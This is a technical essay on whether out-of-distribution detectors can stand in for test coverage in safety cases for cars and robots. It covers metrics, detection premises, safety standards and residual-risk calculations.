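# Out-of-distribution detection as a substitute for test coverage in safety arguments

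## Why testing cannot cover everything, and what a detector is supposed to add

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of techniques for recognising, while a machine-learning system runs, that an input does not come from the same distribution as the system's training data. Most of the methods come from research on image classification. Developers of cars, aircraft and robots cannot test a learned component on every input that might make it cause harm, but with a detector they can argue that the untested inputs will at least set off an alarm.

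Pedestrian detection in cars shows how a system can do well in a standard test and still fail in conditions the test leaves out. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reports an example in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The 2023 Honda CR-V had earned a night-time rating of "advanced" with the standard IIHS dummy, which wears a black shirt and blue trousers. Researchers then dressed a dummy in black, put reflective strips on its limbs and joints in a pattern like the one on road workers' outfits, and drove at it in the dark at 25 mph. The CR-V did not slow down in any run. It had also done poorly on low beams when the dummy wore plain black, so the Mazda CX-5 gives a clearer comparison. Under the recommended crosswalk lighting, the Mazda slowed by 84% for the dummy in black but did not slow at all for the same dummy with strips.

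Nobody knows quite why, but Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, suggest that the strips may have broken the human outline into segments. They also worry that standard mannequins encourage narrow design. A later test by the motoring organisation AAA, *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), is consistent with this concern. Newer cars avoided the standard dummy at night in 60% of runs, up from 0% in 2019, but the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

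A developer who wants to put such a system on the road usually has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains how this argument extends to the learned component. Engineers start from what the whole vehicle must not do, work out how the component could contribute to it, and set safety requirements for the component. To address the inputs the component might receive, the developer can make a coverage claim, that testing included every kind of input that could lead to harm. The reflective strips are a counterexample to that claim for any car whose only test dummy wore black and blue. The developer can instead make a detection claim, that the system will flag the hazardous inputs that testing missed,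 in time for a safe response.

### What a held-out test measures

Evidence about a learned component usually comes from a held-out test set, labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. If the model fails on *k* of *n* test inputs, *k/n* estimates the chance that it will fail on the next input, provided that this input comes from the same process as the test inputs. Hodge and colleagues call this condition the "closed-world assumption".

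In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) show how far a valid error rate for clean images can understate the error rate for degraded ones. They trained a small object-detection model to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in its training data. By a strict standard of accuracy, it was wrong on about 20% of them. When they degraded the same images, it was wrong on 29% with the heaviest fog and 82% with the heaviest sensor noise.

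The figure is also an average, so it can hide rare failures. If a kind of traffic sign appears once in 100,000 images, a random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, since (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.905. Even if the model misreads that sign every time, the true failure rate rises by at most 0.001 percentage points, but a fleet that reads a million signs a day would encounter it about ten times a day.

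More testing helps if there are few kinds of rare event. Philip Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, worked through two cases in slides for a NASA workshop. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and the developer tests for a billion miles.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, each appearing once per 100 million miles. In 1 billion miles of driving, testers meet every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each appearing once per 100 billion miles, the testers still meet about a thousand surprises, but these cover only about 1% of the kinds. Fixing all of them increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

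The case against the coverage claim is empirical and depends on how heavy the tail of rare events is. For road traffic, the signs are not encouraging. Rivers (2026) reported in November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. This doesn't measure the tail, but it shows that a large, experienced fleet still meets situations it mishandles. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, adds that an input can be new even when everything in it is familiar. Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign calls for different driving from a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole.

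Testers can look for failures instead of sampling at random. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends concentrating tests on rare failures, because nearly all random tests on normal data cover safe cases. Its example is a car following another that brakes abruptly, where engineers already know to vary distance and speed. Targeting tests is much harder when nobody has thought of the relevant variable. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The designers had left out an ordinary situation, a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

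### From score to fallback

A detector is meant to help with exactly these inputs, since it needs no list of them. It runs alongside the monitored model, the machine-learning model whose inputs or outputs it watches. For each input *x* it computes a number *s(x)*, here a strangeness score, which should be low for inputs like the training data and high for others. (Many papers use a familiarity score, which runs the other way.) The engineers choose a threshold *t*. If *s(x)* is at or below *t*, the system accepts the input and uses the model's output. If *s(x)* is above *t*, the detector raises an alarm and the system starts its fallback, such as slowing, stopping or handing over to a person. Written as a chain:

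input → score → comparison with the threshold → alarm → fallback → safe state before harm occurs

The detection claim covers every step from detecting an unfamiliar input to responding safely, but a good detection score supports only the first step. In the Arizona crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's sensors had picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never slowed the car for her. With 1.2 seconds left, it relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at her phone, to take over.

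A driverless Waymo in Austin initially did better in January 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Neither vehicle is known to have used an OOD detector, but a detector's alarm would have triggered the same kind of fallback.

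### Three boundaries

"Unfamiliar input" can mean at least three different things, and a safety case that slides between them will claim more than its evidence supports.

The operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as road type, weather and speed. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, the ODD of a car built for the European market includes an ordinary German speed-limit sign but not a Chinese traffic sign. A system can often check whether it is inside its ODD without using the model, for instance by reading its position from satellite navigation.

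The training distribution depends on what the developers collected, regardless of what they specified. It includes a speed-limit sign they photographed thousands of times, but not a legitimate European sign they never came across, although that sign is well within the ODD. If the European sign closely resembles the familiar ones, it is a near-distribution novelty. Training data can also fall outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues checked their runway data against the ODD for the landing task, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, about 64%, lay inside it.

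The edge of the training distribution is also blurry. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. They argue that there is no simple answer to when the pictures left the training distribution, and that strictly speaking only the training images themselves are unambiguously inside it.

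The third boundary is the scope of a model *f*, which Guérin and colleagues define as the set of inputs *x* for which *f(x)* equals the true answer. They call all other inputs out-of-model-scope (OMS). In one of their examples, the model still recognized a cat at the brightest setting, so the image was in scope despite being far from the training data. The model also misclassified an unmodified picture of a frog from the ordinary test set, which made that image out of scope even though it was familiar. A confident error is a wrong output to which the model gives a high confidence score.

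Harm comes from wrong outputs, so the boundary that matters most to a safety argument is model scope, the set of inputs the model handles correctly. An OOD detector instead approximates the edge of the training distribution, which Guérin and colleagues regard as a proxy for model scope. The two can differ, as the dummy with reflective strips shows. It represented a pedestrian at a crosswalk in front of a car doing 25 mph, a situation these braking systems are meant for, yet the Honda and Mazda systems could not handle it. Only the manufacturers could say whether it was outside their training distributions. If the training images included plenty of road workers at night, a perfect OOD detector would have accepted it. The Subaru Forester in the same tests stopped for the dummy in all but one of its 53 runs, so the same input can be within one system's scope and outside another's.

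The vocabulary is not settled, so a reviewer has to check how each paper defines its terms. Hodge and colleagues use "OOD" to cover all three boundaries, while Dario and colleagues reserve it for inputs inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses "out-of-model-scope" for an input that fails to activate the internal features the model relies on, which is not the same as an input the model gets wrong.

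### Counting the errors

Suppose a team tries its detector on 1,000 familiar traffic signs and on 200 novel signs, of kinds for which the model has no label. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar signs | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Novel signs | 60 | 140 | 200 |

Of the 200 inputs the detector should flag, it accepts 60, a miss rate of 30%. Of the 1,000 acceptable inputs, it flags 50, a false alarm rate of 5%. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate and raises the miss rate, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

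Both rates also depend on which inputs the detector is supposed to flag. If it is supposed to flag novel signs, it misses 60 of 200, or 30%. The model has no label for these signs, so it misreads all 200. Suppose it also misreads 40 familiar signs, and the detector flags 5 of them. If the detector is supposed to flag every misread sign, the same detector misses 95 of 240, or about 40%.

Research papers mostly report two other figures. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. The table uses that threshold, so its FPR@95 is 30%, the miss rate at 5% false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) involves no threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) explains it as a ranking probability, which here is the chance that a random OOD input has a higher strangeness score than a random familiar one, with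 ties counting half. If three familiar signs score 1, 2 and 4 and two novel signs score 3 and 5, the novel sign scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A system in service runs at a chosen threshold, and AUROC alone does not determine how many novel inputs it accepts there.

A safety engineer can badly misread a detector's false positive rate (FPR). In most engineering, a false positive is a false alarm. The OOD literature usually treats the familiar input as the "positive", so a false positive is a novel input that the detector let through, which is the dangerous error. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early source for the metric, defines it this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does. Two readers using different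 definitions would correctly calculate false positive rates of 5% and 30% from the table above.

Papers also differ on which inputs count as positives. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that some treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their "FPR95" is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. It adds that papers using one convention cite papers using the other without explaining the difference. Dario and colleagues, writing about safety monitors, use "false positive" to mean a false alarm. Hodge and colleagues sensibly ask for measurable detector requirements and suggest a template: a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%. Unless the requirement also states which inputs are the positives, a supplier could meet it with a detector that rarely stops the car unnecessarily but misses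 most OOD inputs.

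## Write the claim as premises that can be checked

No single experiment can check the detection claim, because it mixes a claim about the world with claims about the detector, the vehicle and the monitored model. A reviewer can get further by splitting it into five premises:

1. Hazardous untested inputs differ from tested ones in a way the detector measures.
2. The detector flags enough of them.
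3. The alarm comes in time.
4. The fallback is safe in the situation that set off the alarm.
5. Inputs that pass are as safe as the test results say.

The claim needs all five premises. Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for an observation that would undermine a premise. It helps to write the defeaters down before running the tests, since a team that has already built its detector will be tempted to excuse a bad result.

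The **difference** premise is that hazardous inputs score higher than ordinary ones. A detector works from measurable features, such as pixel values or activity inside the model, so a hazard will not raise the score if those features look ordinary. Hodge and colleagues call this the "feature gap", because two objects can differ completely in meaning and still share a texture or a shape. Koopman's pedestrian with a hand on a stop sign may well be such a case. To support the premise, developers would start from the hazard analysis, stage or collect examples of each way the component could contribute to harm, and show that these examples score higher than ordinary inputs. The premise fails if any kind of hazardous input scores in the same range as familiar inputs.

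There is some reason to expect such inputs. Ryan and McDermid point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that engineers describe an operating domain in human terms, such as weather and road layout, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. In their example, a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, may not be the ones that are hard for the model. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the model to find the domain it can handle, though they are unsure how feasible that is.

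**Detection rate.** "Enough" has to be a number derived from the safety target, and the next section calculates it. The evidence is a miss rate, measured at the threshold the system will use, on hazardous inputs that were not used to build or tune the detector. A miss rate above the required number would defeat the premise. A single kind of novelty that the detector never flags could also defeat it, even if the average miss rate is low enough. Developers can only measure misses on novelties that somebody has collected, so testing the detector raises the same coverage problem that the detector was supposed to remove.

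The timing premise is that the alarm leaves enough time for the fallback to work. A car at 25 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop. If a pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead, the system has about one second to compute the score, raise the alarm and start braking. The evidence for this premise is a time budget that uses the detector's worst-case running time, not its average. A logged run in which the alarm left less time than the fallback needed would show the premise is false. Published research seldom helps, since Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

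**Fallback.** Stopping, often the default fallback, is not always safe. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car on a motorway that reacts to a sign meant only for traffic taking the exit. If it stops abruptly on the main carriageway, it may cause an accident. Developers therefore need to test the fallback in the situations that set off alarms, including false alarms, which trigger the same manoeuvre. The defeater is a case in which the alarm worked but the response still led to danger, as when the remote assistant gave a wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

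**Accepted inputs.** This premise can fail even if the detector catches every novel input. In an invented example, a car's model misreads 2% of daytime images and 10% of night-time ones, and night images make up a tenth of the test set, so the test error is 2.8%. If the car then does half its driving at night, the error rises to 6%, although every image is familiar and the detector correctly flags none of them. To support the premise, developers would recompute the error rate on the test inputs that the detector accepts, and show that the mix of accepted inputs is similar in service. A higher error rate among accepted inputs in service would show that the premise is false.

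### An assurance argument for a simulated robot

*Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, which Eilers, Burton and colleagues presented at a 2023 workshop, makes an argument of this kind for an agent that learned by trial and reward to cross a 10-by-10 grid without hitting obstacles. The top claim is that the remaining risk of a collision is sufficiently low. The paper lays out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. It treats the detector as one of several complementary measures.

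They require the detector to find "novel data that relates to an increase of risk", accurately and early enough for the system to reach a safe state. That covers the first four premises fairly well. They address the premise about accepted inputs only indirectly, in their list of defeaters. One defeater is that test results may not show how well the agent generalises, because nobody can cover unknown corner cases. They also list an incomplete description of the operating environment, wrong assumptions about perception, and causes of failure that the analysis overlooked.

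The detector is an ensemble, a group of agents trained in parallel on the same task. At each position it counts how many agents choose each of the four moves and computes the variance of those counts. With ten agents, for example, a unanimous vote gives counts of 10, 0, 0 and 0 and a variance of 18.75, while a split of 3, 3, 2 and 2 gives a variance of 0.25. Low variance means the agents disagree, which the detector treats as a sign that the position is unfamiliar.

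But agents also disagree when two routes are equally good. If the goal lies diagonally up and to the right, five may vote for "up" and five for "right", and the variance falls to 6.25 even though nothing is unfamiliar. Eilers and colleagues correct for this by replacing the unknown obstacle with a known one and comparing the variance before and after. If the agents disagree just as much about the known obstacle, novelty is not the cause. The correction assumes that the system knows which object to replace, which is a large part of what the detector in a real robot has to find out. Eilers and colleagues leave the question of how to find a suitable familiar object for the comparison to future work.

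Eilers and colleagues then tried every position of the agent and of one unknown obstacle. Without a detector, the mean probability of hitting the obstacle was 4.16%. The plain ensemble reduced it to 0.39%, and the corrected version reduced it 17-fold, to 0.25%. Both had a false alarm rate of about 11%. Only the corrected version meets the assumed target of 0.3%, but that target is illustrative, and they do not derive it from an acceptable collision rate.

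The collision figures also assume that the fallback always works, meaning that after every alarm the agent takes another route and misses the obstacle. The experiment therefore gives evidence only about the detection rate, for one obstacle in a very simple world. It cannot test timing, because the agent moves step by step through a grid. A developer could use the paper as a template for the argument, but not as evidence for a different system.

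### Detection before and after release

An OOD detector need not wait until the system is in service. Hodge and colleagues, whose October 2025 review covers the whole development lifecycle, find a use for detection at every stage:

| Stage | Use of OOD detection |
|---|---|
| System specification | Engineers set measurable detection requirements and design the system so that an alarm can trigger a response |
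| Data management | Developers look for gaps in the data and for examples that do not belong |
| Model learning and verification | Developers and independent testers find conditions in which the model does poorly; the results can count towards the decision to release |
| Operation | The system flags strange inputs and slower shifts, and starts a fallback or prompts retraining |

The shifts can be sudden, as when the lights fail in a warehouse, or gradual, as when crops grow around a farm robot. If they lead to retraining, the developer also has to revise the ODD and the safety case. Before release, developers mostly use the detector to improve testing, by finding conditions they still need to collect data on and test. This use is easier to defend than using the detector in place of test coverage, because a miss at this stage leaves the developer no worse off than having no detector.

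Hodge and colleagues also warn in their review that some authors "conflate safe/unsafe with ID/OoD", where ID means in-distribution. The misread frog came from the ordinary test set, so it was in-distribution, yet the model got it wrong. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings should have no trouble under black ones, but a general-purpose detector may still raise an alarm. A good benchmark result therefore supports the premise about detection rate, for the novelties in the benchmark, but gives very little support to the premise about accepted inputs.

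### What standards and guidance ask for

AMLAS gives the most explicit answer on whether detection may replace coverage, because it requires both coverage evidence and monitoring. It is a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component, and the University of York still offered it as current guidance in August 2026, on the page for the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. At the verification stage, developers have to show that their evidence covers the kinds of variation that matter to the safety requirements, and combinations of them. At the deployment stage, they have to monitor whether the assumptions behind the safety case still hold in operation, and limit the risk if one fails. In one example, a car whose pedestrian detector needs daylight measures the light level and hands control to the driver when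 it gets too dark. A note lists statistical comparison of inputs with the training data as one way to monitor.

For road vehicles, the main reference is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448. It covers vehicles that have no fault in the ordinary sense but cannot handle a situation, for instance because they misperceive it. The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios, and each includes an evaluation of the remaining risk. A detector could reduce the risk from unknown scenarios, but the developer would still have to evaluate the risk that remained. The standard also lists monitoring of incidents in the field among the measures for operation, and "test cases with a high coverage of relevant scenarios" among those for verification and validation, so here too detection adds to testing.

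ISO 21448 defines two terms that are useful for the premise about detection rate. An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable risk, such as one accident per so many kilometres. A validation target is a test result that supports the claim that the criterion is met, such as a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The 2022 edition was still the published one in June 2026 but was marked for revision, and a second edition was at the working-draft stage in July.

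ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses AI in road vehicles more directly. It too was in force and marked for revision in June 2026. In the draft's abstract, ISO listed data completeness, architectural measures against failures, and verification and validation as parts of one framework. A runtime detector would count as an architectural measure, alongside the other two parts.

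Developers meet UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, through a safety case, as UL Standards & Engagement explained in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the most recent in June 2026. Its scope assumes that nobody supervises the driving, so a developer can hardly support the fallback premise by citing a driver who is watching the road.

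Ryan and McDermid count the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's machine-learning guidance, Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper (2024), among the documents converging on a rigorously defined ODD. Their objection to human-centred domains applies to any check against such a written ODD. Applicants should confirm with the agency which issue is current.

Of these, AMLAS and ISO 21448 address the question most clearly, and both treat detection as an addition to testing. The published scopes of ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 do not exempt systems with a detector from testing. A developer who wants to cut tests because a system has a detector should have to cite the clause that permits it.

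### The case for a runtime defence

Defenders of the detection claim start from the premise, which its critics mostly accept, that testing cannot cover every possible input. A single high-definition video frame contains about 6.2 million values, and Paterson and colleagues conclude that nobody can provide a complete set of possible inputs for a vision system in the open world. The model will still produce an output for an untested input, and without a runtime defence the vehicle will act on it.

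This is a good argument for some runtime defence, though not necessarily for an OOD detector. A second type of sensor, a rule that limits speed or a narrower ODD might deal with the same hazard. Hodge and colleagues want runtime monitors to cover sensor data, context and the model's outputs as well. They also note that strictly enforcing an ODD means the system cannot be used as widely.

An imperfect detector can still be worth having. Even part of the gridworld's 17-fold reduction would be a large gain in a real system, provided that the false alarms did no harm. But a developer who wants to test less because of the detector has to establish all five premises, and most of the evidence for them comes from tests.

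## Calculate the detection rate that the safety target requires

How good a detector has to be depends on how much of the allowed risk the rest of the system takes up. Safety targets usually apply to a whole function, such as stopping at junctions, so engineers first have to decide how much of the function's allowed risk to assign to the learned component. They usually do this with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could cause it and gives each a probability. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use fault trees to break a whole robot's safety target down into targets for its learned parts. In an example from *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), a learned sign detector has its own failure budget within the fault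 tree for a proximity alert, separate from random hardware faults.

The result is a number such as 0.002, which means the component may fail without warning on at most 2 stop signs in 1,000. The calculation below starts from this number.

### The residual risk

Four quantities determine how often the component fails without warning:

- *q* is the share of inputs in service that fall outside the tested scope.
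- *p_in* is the model's failure rate on inputs inside that scope.
- *d_in* is the share of those failures that a monitor catches.
- *d_out* is the share of out-of-scope inputs that a monitor catches.

"Tested scope" means the conditions that the test set represents. The model still makes mistakes there, but testers can estimate how often. The term therefore differs from Guérin and colleagues' "model scope", which by definition contains no errors.

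Every input is either inside or outside the tested scope, so the law of total probability allows the two cases to be added. Inside, an unflagged failure needs an in-scope input, a failure and a miss by the monitor, which gives (1 − q) × p_in × (1 − d_in). Outside, if every input counts as a failure, only the monitor's misses matter, which gives q × (1 − d_out). Together:

p(unsafe) = p_in(1 − q)(1 − d_in) + q(1 − d_out)

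If 1% of 100,000 inputs are out of scope and a detector catches 90% of them, it misses 100. The model also fails on 1 in 1,000 of the 99,000 in-scope inputs, and no monitor catches those 99 failures. If every miss is a failure, the total is 199 unflagged failures, or 0.00199 per input, just under a target of 0.002.

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, set the failure rate for out-of-scope inputs to 1 because there are infinitely many such inputs and nobody can test the model on a representative sample of them. This seems harsh, since a model trained on German stop signs would probably read most French ones, which look much the same. But a developer would need a representative sample to use a lower rate.

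The assumption also makes q(1 − d_out) an upper bound even if the detector tends to miss the inputs that the model gets wrong. Suppose the model fails on half of all novel inputs and the detector misses 10% of novel inputs. Unflagged failures could then occur on up to 10% of novel inputs, because the model might fail on every input that the detector misses. Multiplying the two rates gives 5%, which is correct only if the detector's misses are independent of the model's failures.

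### The stop-sign example

Kläs and colleagues apply this reasoning to a car that must stop at stop signs on public streets in Germany. A failure occurs when the model detects no stop sign in an image that contains one and the component gives no warning. The target failure rate is 0.002, and they want 99.99% confidence in the test statistics. If they rely on testing alone and the model is never used outside its scope, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in a test set of 100,000. Missing 200 would match the target exactly but leave no margin for chance.

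Then they add the other terms one at a time. The last column of the table shows the result if 0.1% of the test labels are wrong and, in the worst case, each one hides a failure.

| What the argument includes | Failure rate allowed in testing | Same, with 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Out-of-scope use, *q* = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor that catches 30% of in-scope failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
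| A GPS check that catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Out-of-scope use takes 0.0005 off the budget. The in-scope monitor more than offsets this, even though it is credited with catching only 30% of failures. It caught 85 of about 200, or 42.5%, but that sample is too small to support a claim above 30% at 99.99% confidence.

The GPS check affects the other term. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of all out-of-scope use is driving outside Germany, and that the check catches 99% of it. The check catches none of the rest, such as redesigned signs, so *d_out* is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. They chose a location check because they see no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for a learned out-of-scope detector. A learned detector would also be a poor choice here because, as Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) think in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, standard detectors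 are unlikely to tell a picture of Munich from one of another German city.

With both measures in place, the allowed failure rate is higher than the target itself. A detection claim is therefore an argument for accepting a model because of its monitors, even though the model would be unacceptable alone. That argument is fragile, because if 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the allowed failure rate falls back to 0.0015, the same as with perfect labels and no detection.

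The formula printed in the paper subtracts *p_in* × *d_in* for the failures caught in scope, but the exact term is *p_in* × (1 − *q*) × *d_in*. The printed formula therefore understates the risk by *p_in* × *q* × *d_in*. Here that is 0.002 × 0.0005 × 0.30, or 3 in 10 million, which is too small to change any of the limits in the table. The exact formula is still safer to use, especially where *q* is large.

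### Solving for the detector

Kläs and colleagues fix the detection rates and ask how good the model has to be. Someone who reviews a detection claim usually has the opposite problem: the model exists, its failure rate is known, and the question is what the detector must achieve. Rearranging the formula for a target *T* gives:

d_out ≥ 1 − [T − p_in(1 − q)(1 − d_in)] / q

The term in square brackets is the target risk minus the risk from in-scope failures. With a target of 0.002, a *p_in* of 0.001, a *q* of 0.01 and no in-scope monitor, it equals 0.00101. Dividing by *q* gives 0.101, so the detector may miss about 10% of novel inputs and *d_out* must be at least 0.90.

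If the target is stricter, at one failure per million inputs, and one input in a thousand is out of scope, the detector may miss at most one in a thousand out-of-scope inputs. This holds even if the model never fails inside its scope, so improving the model further cannot raise that limit.

At the looser target, the required detection rate depends heavily on the model. If *p_in* is 0.002 instead of 0.001, in-scope failures use up almost the whole budget, and the detector may miss only 0.2% of novel inputs instead of 10%. A monitor that caught half of the in-scope failures would bring the required detection rate back to 90%. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes such monitors as "safety wrappers", which withhold some of a classifier's wrong answers.

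The required rate also applies to the whole chain from the detector's score to the safe state. Suppose a detector flags 95% of novel inputs, 99% of those alarms come in time, and the fallback works after 95% of the timely alarms. Each rate is above 0.90, but their product is 0.893, just short of the 0.90 needed in the first example.

### How much depends on *q*

Testers can measure *p_in* and *d_in* on labelled data, but *q* usually has to be estimated. The table shows the largest share of novel inputs that the detector may miss at different values of *q* when there is no in-scope monitor.

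| *q* | Target 0.002, *p_in* = 0.001 | Target one in a million, *p_in* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | no limit | 1% |
| 0.001 | no limit | 0.1% |
| 0.002 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.001% |

In the middle column, the system needs a detector if *q* is one in a hundred but not if it is one in a thousand. I don't expect experts to tell those two values apart reliably for events that they have, by definition, seldom seen. If a developer assumes a *q* of 0.01, a detector with a detection rate of 0.90 would just meet the target. But if the true *q* is 0.05, the unflagged failure rate is about 0.006, three times the target, even though neither the model nor the detector has become any worse.

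Kläs and colleagues estimate *q* from fleet data on where cars have driven and how often sign designs have changed, and from expert judgement that errs on the pessimistic side. They also let *q* grow over time as signs, buildings and vehicles change, so a claim that holds at release may not hold later. In their example, if *q* reached 0.002 and nothing detected out-of-scope use, the whole budget would be used up and even a perfect model would not meet the target.

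Better data can narrow the estimate. Cheng and colleagues suggest installing the sensors first in cars sold with ordinary driver assistance, whose owners drive in all reasonable conditions, and recording for about a year. They want the recordings for testing detectors, but these would also show how often cars leave the intended domain. The recordings would provide little information about signs that do not exist yet.

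### Monitors in later quantitative arguments

Research since 2022 has produced better estimates for the in-scope half of the formula than for the out-of-scope half. For example, an uncertainty wrapper is software around a model that gives each output an upper bound on the chance that it is wrong. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups by conditions such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Developers then count the model's errors in each group on separate data and calculate the bound. The system can raise *d_in* by refusing outputs whose bound is too high. A second part of the wrapper estimates the chance that the model is outside its scope, for instance from the car's position.

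In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built an uncertainty wrapper that combines successive images of the same German traffic sign. For 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee an error probability of at most 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. But they selected only in-scope data and left out the wrapper's scope check, so the guarantee has no bearing on *q* or *d_out*.

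Their experiment also shows why the choice of unit in the formula matters. A car sees a sign in many frames, and the model's errors across those frames are correlated. The model misread 7.89% of single images. If errors were independent, a majority vote over ten images would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong 3.69% of the time, because fog or a dirty lens affects many frames in a row. Detector misses may well cluster in the same way, so a reviewer should ask for rates per sign or per encounter, not per frame.

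The formula can also mislead developers who treat the detection rate as a fixed property of the monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, trained a simulated car in stages and paired each version with the same lidar-based emergency brake. In the easiest traffic, further training cut the car's crash rate without the brake from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. The brake prevented 76% of those crashes before the further training and 57% after it, because the car had learned to avoid many of the situations that the brake handled well. With the brake on, the better-trained car crashed slightly more often than the earlier version.

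Reusing the old prevention rate for the new car would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all traffic levels, but the simulation produced 0.174. Both cars drove very poorly, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of its size. Even so, it means developers have to measure *d_in* again whenever they retrain the model.

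*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) puts an actual OOD detector into a fault tree. An alarm makes the car brake, and a late alarm counts as no alarm. The paper weights a missed hazard three times as heavily as needless braking, and tunes the OOD detector and the object detector together because they share the limited capacity of a small computer. In simulated rain, the risk score fell from 0.634 to 0.210, a 67% reduction. The abstract reports a 42.3% reduction, but that figure is approximately the difference between the two scores, not the reduction relative to the starting score.

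The result is still hard to apply to real roads because it depends on how common novel inputs are. Eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset count as OOD, which is far more novelty than most cars would encounter. Yuhas and Easwaran warn that the calculated risk is valid only if the data contain the same mix of edge cases as real operation, and that developers may have no feasible way to guarantee this.

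A developer with labelled test data can also measure the remaining risk directly instead of calculating it from separate terms. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls this risk the "residual hazard" and pairs it with an "availability cost", the useful output lost to the monitor. On the runway images, Dario and colleagues reduced the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.127 by checking both the ODD and the training distribution, at an availability cost of 0.275. This measurement doesn't assume independence, but it holds only for the mix of inputs in the test set, so the developer still has to estimate *q*.

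Small samples also make these measurements uncertain. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a monitor that caught 29 of 31 failures of a vision system, or 93.5%. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 79%, so the true detection rate could be below the 90% required in the first example.

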